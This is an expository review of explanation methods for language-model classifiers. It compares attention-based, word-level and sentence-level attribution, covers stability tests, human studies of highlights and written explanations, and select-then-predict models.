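If attention weights on certain tokens were responsible for a model's behaviour, raising them should change that behaviour. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this on four language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They focused on articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers believe help a model retain earlier context. In every head of every layer, they added a bonus to these tokens' scores before the softmax. With the largest bonus, average attention to the tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

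GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not get significantly better at using context. OPT-1.3B got slightly better over short distances and slightly worse over long ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not control it. In their view, the information in a comma's vector matters, not how much attention the comma then receives. In support, they found that inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words, though they also put the random words in random places.

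The experiment supports this conclusion only weakly. Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved for tokens five positions back, but did not check this at the longer distances where they report no benefit. Their methods section doesn't define the outcome they measured after adding the bonus, and its only formula for "degradation" describes how attention itself falls with distance.

Dangal and Shakya also misread a second experiment. They gave the models four similar facts about invented names and checked whether the right name ranked above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. This order matches the models' attention, which falls least with distance in OPT and most in GPT-2, but Dangal and Shakya present the gap between OPT and LLaMA as the opposite of what attention would predict. The results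 within each model are better evidence for their view. OPT succeeded in only 36.0% of trials when the fact was 10 tokens back, even though average attention is much higher at that distance. Even this comparison is uncertain, because moving the fact further back also put more space between it and the others.

This study does not necessarily contradict AT2, because it applied the same bonus in all heads, whereas AT2 relies on heads differing greatly in how informative they are. Raising attention in every head might not help the few useful ones, or might disrupt them. The experiment is a reason to distrust average attention, which also did badly in the AT2 tests, but it is weak evidence about individual heads.

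### What a high score means

Scores that predict the effect of ablation can be low even for a passage that supports the answer, a problem Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) examine in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. If a page of software documentation supports an answer but the model also learned the fact in training, removing the page changes little, so it gets a low score, just like an irrelevant page. Top-k drop and LDS cannot detect this problem because both measure the effect of removal. Trinh and colleagues compared how four attribution methods ranked passages before and after fine-tuning a model. With Llama 3 8B, the two rankings had an overlap of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

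Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful because, they argue, a passage that supports the answer still contributes when the model already knows the fact. Whether that is right depends on what the reader wants to learn from the score. If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a low score correctly shows that the answer didn't depend on it. The score misleads only a reader who wants to know whether the answer has support. Trinh and colleagues did not test AT2, but it probably has the same limitation because it learns from ablations.

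Cheng and colleagues built their method, Jevidence, for the reader who wants support. Like AT2, it learns coefficients for the attention heads from ablations, in this case by deleting one sentence or table row at a time. It also uses the attention from positions just before the end of the prompt, which accounted for most of its advantage over AT2. It adds only 2–7% to a classifier's running time. In 20 of 24 models, its top choice matched evidence marked by people more often than did the top choice from the ablation scores used to train it. This is partly because ablating one unit at a time misses duplicated evidence, which attention can still identify.

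Jevidence can also find the evidence for the right answer when the model has given a wrong one. This helps someone check the answer, but the highlighted sentence then can't be the reason for the model's mistake. Developers can therefore use the same attention weights to estimate what an answer depended on or to find what supports the correct answer, depending on how they train and test the scores. Raw weights do neither reliably in a transformer, so they don't explain its output, but they are useful raw material, at least for models whose developers have measured with ablations which heads to use.

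## Removing whole sentences instead of single words

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ablations to learn which attention heads to trust, and LIME and SHAP also work by removing parts of the text. All of these methods require a choice of how much to remove at a time. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) argue for deleting whole sentences instead of single words. They compare their method with word-level LIME and don't test attention, so their results are evidence about how much text to remove, not about attention weights.

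### Deleting words leaves unnatural text

According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), LIME makes each altered copy of a text by choosing distinct words at random and deleting every occurrence of them. The number of words chosen is equally likely to be anything from one to the total number of distinct words, so on average LIME deletes about half of them.

When a single word is deleted, the output may change only because the text has become strange, as Bastings and Filippova warned. Rychener and colleagues imagine a classifier that always recognises the sentiment of natural text but gives the opposite label when there is no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" would flip the label.

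To measure the damage, they took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and made two altered versions of each, one with a random sentence removed and one with the same number of words removed from random places. They used BERT to turn the originals and the altered versions into vectors. They compared each altered set with the originals using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. The distance was 8.6 when words were removed and 4.1 when a sentence was removed.

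They also trained a classifier to tell from the vectors whether a passage was intact, a task where guessing would be right half the time. With five words missing, the classifier was right 81% of the time using BERT's vectors and 92% using vectors from ELECTRA, another transformer. With a whole sentence missing, it was right only 57% and 60% of the time. But with vectors from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, it could still detect a missing sentence 70% of the time on Wikipedia and 76% on reviews, news and Reddit posts.

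A model may still label a text correctly after a detectable change, so Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) measured accuracy in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They removed the same random tokens in five ways. When RoBERTa classified sentences from film reviews, cutting the tokens out made it up to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than leaving them in place and blocking all attention to them. Because the tokens were the same, the gap must come from the method of removal.

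Hase and colleagues argue that a model's output on text unlike its training data depends partly on chance factors, such as its random starting parameters. Word scores computed from such outputs therefore reflect those factors as well as what the model learned, which readers don't expect.

Researchers have tried several remedies that keep the word as the unit:

- Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, average the output over plausible replacements for a missing word. In the tests that Hase and colleagues ran, models were often more than 10 points less accurate with this method than with the best alternative.
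- Hase and colleagues add a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed. This raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on intact texts by 0.7 points on average. However, it requires training the model differently from the start.
- Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model alone and learn a simple linear correction for its outputs on damaged inputs. It reduced the tendency of damaged inputs to push the model towards particular labels, including on medical exam questions. But their evidence that explanations improve comes from brain scans, not text.

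Deleting sentences is simpler than any of these, though it doesn't guarantee natural text. If a review introduces an actor in one sentence and says "he" in the next, deleting the first leaves a pronoun that refers to nobody.

### Fewer combinations to try

Rychener and colleagues' other argument is about computing time. Each part of a text can be present or absent, so a text with n parts has 2ⁿ possible subsets. The Wikipedia passages in their test collection have 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences on average:

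2^137.7 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁴¹ subsets of words

2^5.1 ≈ 34 subsets of sentences

Running the classifier on 20 altered copies covers 58% of the sentence subsets but less than one part in 10⁴⁰ of the word subsets.

LIME doesn't need to try every subset, so these figures overstate the problem. It fits one coefficient per distinct word, so for a passage of this length it needs roughly a hundred copies before the data alone can determine all the coefficients. If it deletes whole sentences instead, a passage of five sentences needs only about six copies. With too few copies, the scores depend heavily on which words LIME deleted. This may be one reason its results vary across repeated runs, which *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) mentions as a known weakness.

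### How the method works

Rychener and colleagues call their method GUTEK. It has three steps:

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Delete some sentences, run the classifier on what remains, and repeat. GUTEK starts with the copies that lack the fewest sentences, so that they stay close to the original.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the classifier's output from which sentences are present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

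Suppose a film review reads "The photography is lovely. The villain is the worst I have seen. I watched it on a Tuesday." The table shows invented outputs for the full review and for every version with one or two sentences removed.

| Sentences left in the text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.8 |
| Villain, Tuesday | 0.9 |
| Photography, Tuesday | 0.3 |
| Photography, villain | 0.8 |
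| Photography | 0.3 |
| Villain | 0.9 |
| Tuesday | 0.4 |

A weighted sum fits these results exactly. It starts at 0.4, subtracts 0.1 if the photography sentence is present, adds 0.5 if the villain sentence is present, and adds nothing for the Tuesday sentence. GUTEK would therefore present the villain sentence as the main reason for the negative label and the photography sentence as weak evidence against it.

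Real classifiers are rarely this simple. Suppose we replace the photography sentence with "The plot makes no sense", and the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 if either complaint is present and 0.2 if only the Tuesday sentence is left. Deleting one sentence at a time now changes nothing, which is the redundancy that Serrano and Smith encountered. GUTEK can detect this redundancy from the copy that lacks both complaints, and its regression gives each complaint a score of about 0.26. But it also gives the Tuesday sentence −0.09, although that sentence has no effect, because GUTEK's scores have the same limitation as AT2's plain sum.

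### A benchmark built from questions and answers

Checking such scores requires knowing which sentence the classifier used. *QUACKIE* (2020), an earlier paper by the same team, introduced a benchmark for this. It uses questions about short passages in which annotators have marked the answer. The classifier only has to decide whether the passage answers the question. For "When did the Normans attack Dyrrachium?", the passage contains a sentence about a Norman invasion in 1185. If the classifier correctly decides that the question has an answer, the benchmark treats that sentence as the true reason.

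This avoids asking people what a good reason would look like, which would measure plausibility. Rychener and colleagues chose the sentence rather than the answer alone because a model needs the words around "Paris" to determine that a passage names the capital of France.

The main measure, overlap, is the percentage of passages where the method's highest-scoring sentence is the answer sentence. The table shows this percentage for the Wikipedia passages and two models, a RoBERTa classifier and an ALBERT model that looks for the answer. For LIME and the gradient scores, which work on words, a sentence's score is the sum of its words' scores.

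| Method | Altered copies per passage | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| LIME on words | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME on words | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| Gradient scores of words | none | 74.7 | 91.1 |
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |

With 10 copies, GUTEK finds the answer sentence more than twice as often as LIME, and still finds it much more often when LIME gets 100. LIME normally uses 5,000 copies, but the team estimated that this would take close to 200 days on one graphics processor. They tried 1,000 copies on a random subset of passages, and GUTEK still scored higher. On Reddit posts, which average almost nine sentences, GUTEK's result for RoBERTa fell to 71.6% with 10 copies but rose to 80.6% with 100.

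### How much of the gain comes from the unit

A benchmark whose correct answer is always a sentence favours methods that score sentences. GUTEK only has to rank about five candidates, while LIME has to estimate scores for more than a hundred words, and adding up those scores also adds up their errors. GUTEK could not complete a benchmark that required identifying the decisive word.

The two methods also differ in how much text they remove. LIME removes about half of the words on average, whereas GUTEK with 10 copies of a five-sentence passage never needs to remove more than two sentences. Rychener and colleagues did not test LIME's sampling method on sentences, so their figures can't separate the effect of removing sentences instead of words from the effect of staying close to the original text.

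*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that the sampling matters. It compares a modified version of LIME, which changes at most three units at a time, with an ordinary version that had the same units and at least as many runs of the model. On news summaries, the modified version was better at finding the parts of the article that most affected the summary. Some of GUTEK's advantage probably comes from its sampling too.

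The gradient scores in the table complicate the case against scoring words, because they are also computed for individual words, yet for ALBERT they find the answer sentence slightly more often than GUTEK does. Computing them requires no deletions, so they are not affected by unnatural text or the number of subsets. This suggests that the problem is deleting many random words rather than scoring words. GUTEK still works without access to the model's internals, and it did much better than gradients on RoBERTa.

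The benchmark treats the answer sentence as the correct explanation, which has weaknesses of its own. The question collection's paper reports that 86.4% of its questions require only one sentence, so for the rest the answer sentence is only part of the reason. The benchmark's paper also tests whether the models depended on the answer sentence. Removing everything else lowered RoBERTa's probability that the question has an answer by only 0.03 on average, while removing the answer sentence lowered it by 0.62. Because the probability nearly always changed by either 0 or 1, RoBERTa must have still treated about 38% of the questions as answerable without the answer sentence. For those questions, the answer sentence was enough for the decision but not necessary.

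### What the rest of the sentence adds

Rychener and colleagues also think sentences are more informative than single words. For one negative film review, LIME highlighted "worst" and GUTEK picked the sentence that contained it. The sentence shows that the reviewer meant the worst villain, not the worst screenplay or story. Rychener and colleagues concede that a highlighted word is easier to take in at a glance.

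The classifier in this example weighted words by how often they occur, and such classifiers normally ignore word order, so it would have treated "worst" the same way if the word had described the screenplay. Showing the whole sentence helps the reader understand the review, but it also suggests that the classifier took into account what "worst" referred to, which it probably didn't. The single word is therefore a more faithful explanation of this classifier's decision, even though the sentence is more plausible. Models such as BERT do combine words, so the context may well be part of the reason for their decisions.

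Sentences don't suit every text. Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may be better for tweets, where words depend less on one another. A tweet may also be a single sentence, which leaves no other sentences to rank it against. But deleting single words doesn't always help with short texts. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age", where the classifier's confidence in "positive" stays at 1.0 whichever word is missing. Rychener and colleagues suggest deleting whole paragraphs from long texts whose sentences depend strongly on each other.

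They also cite work by Zafar and colleagues, who independently found that sentence scores are more robust than word scores.

### Sentences first, then the words inside them

A developer can use different units for different parts of a text. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) describes a method that scores whole documents, then the sentences in the documents that matter most, and finally the words in the highest-scoring sentences. This avoids spending computing time on words in passages that had little effect.

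Monteiro Paes and colleagues do the same with sentences and smaller units. Their models generate text, so they measure how much each change to the input lowers the probability of the original output, or how different the new output is. They score all the sentences first, then split the top one to three into phrases or words and score everything again, keeping the other sentences whole. Their version of LIME uses ten altered copies of the input per unit. For a passage of five sentences with 27 words each, scoring the sentences takes 50 copies. Splitting the top sentence into words leaves 27 words and four whole sentences to score, which takes another 310 copies. The total is 360, compared with 1,350 for scoring all 135 words directly.

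They compared this approach with PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring tokens. For each method, they removed the parts it ranked highest, up to 20% of the text, and measured the effect on the output. For one summarisation model, the average effect was 14.7 with their method and 10.7 with PartitionSHAP. For question answering, the gap was much smaller, at 61.2 against 59.4. Removing one unit at a time scored 59.9 on that task.

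In a survey of 88 people who work with language models, 56.2% preferred highlights that mixed sentences and smaller units, and 43.8% preferred sentences only. The difference was not statistically significant.

Narrowing down this way saves computing time, but as Rychener and colleagues point out, the word stage still produces unnatural text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce this problem by changing only a few units at once. A mistake in the first stage is harder to fix, because a decisive word in a low-scoring sentence never receives its own score.

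Yoshikawa, Kimura and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property*, estimate both levels together. When a program scores words and sentences separately, the most important word can turn out to be in a sentence that gets a low score. Their method prevents most such conflicts by requiring each sentence's score to equal the sum of its words' scores:

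αⱼ = Σ_d βⱼ_d

Here αⱼ is the score of sentence j and βⱼ_d is the score of its word d. The results for sentences help correct noisy word scores, and vice versa. The test used Amazon reviews and a BERT classifier, and masked words and sentences in order of their scores. The word scores were better than those of every other method tested. The sentence scores, based on only five copies altered at the sentence level, were better only when the method also had at least 200 copies with masked words.

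The requirement can also force the word and sentence scores to agree when the model's behavior doesn't support it. A classifier's output may change very differently when a few words are removed than when a whole sentence is, and Yoshikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may then get worse. They recommend checking how well the fitted sums predict the classifier's outputs, since a poor fit is a warning that neither set of scores describes the model well.

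Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, work only with sentences, which they regard as the smallest units that express a complete thought. They train a separate network to predict which sentences of a prompt influenced a given sentence of the answer. Once trained, the network takes little compute to use because it needs no further runs of the language model. But they describe its scores as observational, not causal, so checking whether the answer depended on a sentence still requires ablation.

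## Word highlights and sentence highlights compared on the same texts

Rychener and colleagues compared methods that differ both in the unit they score and in how much text they delete. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner comparison by scoring both words and sentences with the same attribution method, either SHAP or Integrated Gradients. They measured which scores are more stable, then tested whether either kind of highlight helps people label texts.

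The comparison covers four transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each), each trained on three collections of texts, which makes 12 settings. The IMDB film reviews average 232 words in 10 sentences, and the medical abstracts average 184 words in 8 sentences. The Wikipedia articles, which the models label as promotional or neutral in tone, average 2,603 words in 117 sentences.

They calculated sentence scores in two ways. With either method, they could add up the scores of a sentence's words. With SHAP, they could also delete whole sentences instead of scoring words. Strictly, only adding up word scores changes just the unit, because deleting whole sentences also changes the texts that the model reads during scoring.

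### Three tests of stability

Each test takes two rankings of the same text, keeps the top quarter of each, and calculates how far they overlap:

overlap = units in both top quarters / units in at least one of them

- In the retrained-model test, the rankings come from two models that differ only in their random starting parameters. On the film reviews, such pairs gave the same label 97–98% of the time. Zafar and colleagues reason that a robust method should explain both models alike, so they want a high overlap.
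- In the untrained-model test, one ranking comes from a copy of the model whose layers after the encoder have random parameters. An explanation should depend on what the model learned, so here they want a low overlap.
- In the repeated-runs test, SHAP scores the same text ten times with the same model. SHAP chooses at random which parts to delete, so its scores vary, and a high overlap is better.

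The table shows in how many of the 12 settings sentences did better than words.

| How sentences got their scores | Retrained model | Untrained model | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, deleting whole sentences | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| SHAP, adding up word scores | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, adding up word scores | 7 | 2 | no random variation |

When SHAP deleted whole sentences, word highlights agreed better than sentence highlights across retrained models in four settings, all on Wikipedia. With Integrated Gradients, sentence highlights did worse than word highlights in ten settings of the untrained-model test.

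How much SHAP's scores vary between runs depends on how many combinations it has to sample. For a text with M units, it used 2M + 2,048 altered copies. A review of ten sentences has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of sentences, fewer than the 2,068 copies, so every run should give nearly the same scores. For words, as with LIME, the copies cover only a tiny share of the subsets. Deleting whole sentences therefore makes SHAP much steadier for the same computing time. Adding up noisy word scores and displaying the totals as sentence scores doesn't provide this benefit.

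### What two unrelated rankings would score

Zafar and colleagues don't report what overlap chance would produce, so the following calculation is our own. Suppose two rankings of a text have nothing to do with each other. If the text has four sentences, the top quarter is a single sentence. The rankings agree on it one time in four, which gives an overlap of 1, and the other three times the overlap is 0. If the text has 200 words, the top quarter is 50 words, and on average 12.5 of them are in both top quarters:

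12.5 / (50 + 50 − 12.5) ≈ 0.14

For words, the overlap rarely falls outside the range from 0.08 to 0.22, and its median is about 0.14. For sentences, the median is 0, although the two sentence rankings are no less related to each other than the two word rankings are.

This matters most in the untrained-model test, where lower overlap counts as better. Zafar and colleagues report the median gap between sentences and words, and chance alone could give sentences a lead of about 14 percentage points on short texts. When SHAP deleted whole sentences, sentences led by 5 to 17 points in the six settings with reviews or abstracts where they did better. They also report that the trained and untrained BERT models had no top sentences in common for 49% of the film reviews. Unrelated rankings would have none in common for 75% of texts with four sentences, 54% with eight and 38% with twelve.

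Another problem is that the untrained BERT model gave the same label as the trained one for only 26% of the film reviews. Each ranking explains its own model's label, so for most reviews the two rankings explained opposite labels. Low overlap is unsurprising in that case and doesn't show that the explanation method is good.

Chance cannot explain every gap. On Wikipedia, for example, sentences led by up to 44 points in the untrained-model test. The Integrated Gradients result is also hard to dismiss, because sentences did worse there even though the measure tends to favour them.

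In the retrained-model test, ranking sentences instead of words can make agreement look better than it is. If two rankings share 45 of their top 50 words, the overlap is 45/55, or 0.82. If they share their single top sentence, the overlap is 1. With BERT and SHAP, the top sentences were identical for 53% of the film reviews, while the top words never were. This could explain part of sentences' lead of 5 to 22 points on film reviews. Wikipedia articles have more sentences to rank, even if the models read only the first 512 tokens, as BERT normally does, so agreement is inflated less. On those articles, sentences fell behind words by 4 to 25 points. Subtracting the overlap between shuffled scores for the same text would make the comparison fairer.

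### Stable scores can still be wrong

A program that always highlighted the first sentence would be perfectly stable across retrained models and repeated runs without explaining any of the models' decisions. Explanations of retrained models should also differ if the models make their decisions for different reasons.

Zafar and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring words or sentences until the model's label changed. With BERT and SHAP on film reviews, they had to delete 15% of the text when deleting words and 61% when deleting sentences. Deleting words changed the label with less text removed in all 12 settings, with both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In the paper's example, the important words are spread over the whole review, so changing the label might require deleting nearly every sentence.

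This test favours word highlights, just as the overlap measure can favour sentence highlights. Deleting a sentence also removes many words that have no effect on the label, and all of them count towards the total. Deleting scattered words leaves unnatural text, which may itself change the label. The figures still show that a single highlighted sentence often leaves out much of what the decision depended on.

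### Labelling texts with and without highlights

For the reader study, Zafar and colleagues recruited people through a paid crowdsourcing site and randomly assigned them to three groups. Each person labelled 50 texts. One group saw no highlights, one saw highlighted words and one saw highlighted sentences. The highlights came from a BERT model and covered 10% of the text.

| Highlights | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: minutes for 50 | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: minutes for 50 |
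|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 35 | 0.62 | 38 |
| Words | 0.80 | 35 | 0.61 | 52 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 35 | 0.65 | 34 |

People were more accurate with sentences than with words on both collections, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. The p-value was 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia. Zafar and colleagues had lowered their significance threshold to 0.017 because they were making several comparisons, and neither result meets it. They still describe the gains from sentence highlights as significant.

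Even these p-values are probably too low. Each person labelled 50 texts, so the 600 to 750 labels per group came from only 12 to 15 people. The statistical test treats every label as independent, even though one careless person could affect 50 of them. People took much longer with highlighted words on Wikipedia, but the paper reports no test of this difference, and times within each group had standard deviations of 19 to 27 minutes.

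People who saw no highlights did best on film reviews. The three groups differed significantly (p = 0.001), and the largest gap was between no highlights and highlighted words. The task was easy, and a few coloured words may have distracted people from reading the review.

The sentence group also didn't always see whole sentences. The limit of ten percent of the text came to 23 words in an average film review, about one sentence, and Zafar and colleagues cut off any highlight that went over it. This kept the amount of highlighting equal, but partly defeated the purpose of highlighting sentences, which is to preserve context.

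### How people misread coloured words

Word highlights may also fail because people don't read the colours as intended. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people sentences from reviews with randomly coloured words. For each of 150 sentences, they asked how important one word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The word's colour was meant to show this importance directly.

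Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings. At the same colour, people rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters. They also gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences and higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment. One participant gave a coloured full stop a 3 because they were uncertain why it would matter. People were partly reporting what they would have found important themselves, so a heatmap may fail to correct their assumptions about the model even when its scores are accurate.

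Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with a fact-checking task, and again in English with real scores from Integrated Gradients. Only colour and word length had a significant effect in all three studies. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) used a similar design and found that the words next to a coloured word also change how important it seems. None of these studies tested coloured sentences, so they don't show whether people read coloured sentences more accurately than coloured words.

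Bar charts removed the effect of word length, but people may not find them helpful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to classify 200 research abstracts each, with attention weights shown in different ways. The experts rated the helpfulness of bars under the words at about 1.6 to 1.8 out of 5 and background colour at 2.1 to 2.6. They rated the model's stated probability much higher, at over 4. A study of five people is weak evidence about experts in general, but it suggests that users sometimes don't even find attention heatmaps helpful.

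### Predicting what the model will do

Labelling a text correctly is a different task from predicting which label the model will choose. Zafar and colleagues measured only correct labelling, because their models were right so often that the two answers would nearly always be the same. The difference matters when a model makes mistakes, because someone who understands the model should be able to predict them too.

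Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared word and sentence highlights on this outcome, with a language model in place of human readers. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each would answer another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The word and sentence scores came from Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised the percentage of exactly correct predictions.

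| Explanation of the first answer | Change in percentage points, range over three models |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Highest-scoring sentence and token | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The sentence helped far more than the token, and giving both led to worse predictions than giving the sentence alone. A sentence is longer than a token, but GPT-5-mini already had the whole passage, so the gain did not come from new text. Giving it three tokens instead of one made little difference.

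These gains may not reflect a better understanding of the model being explained. When Hong and Roth used Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning to predict the other two models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for predicting Llama itself. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and questions that would help predict any competent model. Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the larger ones, and the sentence explanations did not reliably keep their advantage in that test.

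*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the same concern about language models that predict a classifier's outputs. If the predictor can see the class names, it can use prior knowledge to solve the task without using the explanation. In these tests, explanations based on concepts (themes that recur across many texts) gave predictors only a small advantage over no explanation.

People can also predict a classifier's output fairly well just by reading the text. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants with no explanation predicted the model's output correctly 81% of the time for beer reviews and 71% for news. Concept explanations improved their accuracy, but the study did not test word or sentence highlights. A human study comparing word highlights, sentence highlights and no highlights would be needed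 to find out whether the advantage that Hong and Roth measured applies to readers.

### Trusting the model when it is right

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared how well highlights and written reasons help people accept a model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 suggested an answer for each example, and the researchers chose the examples so that it was right 80% of the time. GPT-4 also picked the highlighted phrases and wrote the reasons, so neither kind of explanation came from attribution scores.

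The table gives averages over all 95 people, which we calculated from the paper's figures for the two groups.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71% | 53% | 24% |
| AI's answer | 72% | 71% | 17% |
| Answer and highlights | 73% | 72% | 15% |
| Answer and written reasons | 74% | 77% | 14% |
| Answer, highlights and reasons | 75% | 78% | 12% |

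Written reasons made people significantly more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Highlights had no significant effect on how often people followed wrong answers or rejected right ones. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, and everyone would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. Both kinds took about 11 to 12 seconds per example to read, compared with 6 or 7 for the answer alone.

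Whether written reasons help in such a situation depends on how often the AI is right. When it was right, people made mistakes about 3.4 percentage points less often with written reasons than with the answer alone. When it was wrong, they made mistakes about 6.6 points more often. If those effects stayed the same, written reasons would lower overall accuracy if the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time. This estimate is rough because each person saw only four wrong suggestions per condition.

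Highlights can encourage misplaced trust too. *HoT* (2025) has a language model highlight the facts in its answer that come from the question. People who saw the highlights took almost 25% less time to judge whether an answer was correct. They did better on correct answers, but the highlights also tended to make them believe that an answer was correct. The results may differ from those of the tutoring study because these highlights marked the model's own answer and made it look well supported, while the tutoring study highlighted phrases in the text that people had to judge.

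Showing people passages from the source seems less risky than showing them written explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% were wrong. One group got the full article, another got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third got an explanation written by a language model. People given the paragraphs worked faster than those given the full article and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who got them accepted more answers and caught fewer errors.

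Part of that result comes from the prompt. Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model told to look for errors might have helped people find more. The study is still relevant to products that ask a model to defend its own output.

Written explanations can also draw attention away from the source documents. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the documents behind each verdict. People found these documents the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right, but used them less often when they also had a written explanation. The more people trusted the AI, the more they tended to rely on its explanations rather than the documents.

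Asking people which explanation they trust more would not reveal these effects. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare word highlights with written reasons for why a product review was fake or genuine. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), the average rating was 1.31 for ease of understanding and 1.22 for trust. People found the highlights arbitrary, and some asked for a short note on why the highlighted words mattered.

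The written reasons had little to do with how a classifier had reached its decision. Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then had a language model classify each review itself and give similar reasons, such as an overly promotional tone. They used a second prompt to have it turn the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". The high ratings show that it succeeded, but the study did not measure whether people could tell when the label was wrong.

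## A model that decides from one selected sentence

Sentence scores such as GUTEK's are estimates that a program makes after the decision. A developer can instead build a model that has to select its evidence first. One component, the selector, picks part of the text. A second, the predictor, receives only that part and chooses the label, so a reader knows exactly which text went into the calculation.

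### Learning what to select

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a pair of networks to predict how reviewers had rated a beer's appearance, smell and palate. Nobody showed the selector which words to pick. It marks each word t with zₜ = 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and both networks learn together by minimising

cost = ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

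Here y holds the reviewer's ratings and ŷ the ratings predicted from the selected words alone. The second term counts the selected words, and the third counts how often the selection starts or stops. The penalty is 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ for three neighbouring words in the middle of a review and 3λ₁ + 6λ₂ for three scattered ones, so the selector learns to pick short phrases.

For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance. For an attention model that highlighted about as many words, the figure was 80.6%. This comparison measures whether the words are about the right subject, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The argument for faithfulness is that the design let the predictor use only the selected words.

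### Two measures of dependence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and proposed two measures of whether a model depends on a rationale r. If p is the probability of the label that the model chose for the full text x, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A large drop on the first measure means that the rationale influenced the decision. A drop near zero on the second means that the rationale was enough to produce it. Both measures are necessary. In the invented film review with two complaints, a rationale containing only one complaint scores 0 on both, because that complaint is enough for the label but the model could have reached the same label without it.

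A select-then-predict model passes the sufficiency test automatically, since its predictor receives only the selected sentence. The design doesn't guarantee comprehensiveness, because the selector may leave out other evidence that would have led to the same label.

### Using attention only to select

The four researchers from the two sides of the attention dispute later built a select-then-predict model together. Training a selector and predictor jointly is unstable, because keeping or dropping a word is an all-or-nothing choice and the networks have to learn from random trial selections. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid this with a method called FRESH, which trains the parts separately:

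1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts, and score each token by its attention weight or gradient.
2. Keep the highest-scoring 10–30% of the tokens, or the unbroken stretch of that length with the highest total.
3. Train a new classifier on these snippets alone, and use only this one for the final labels.

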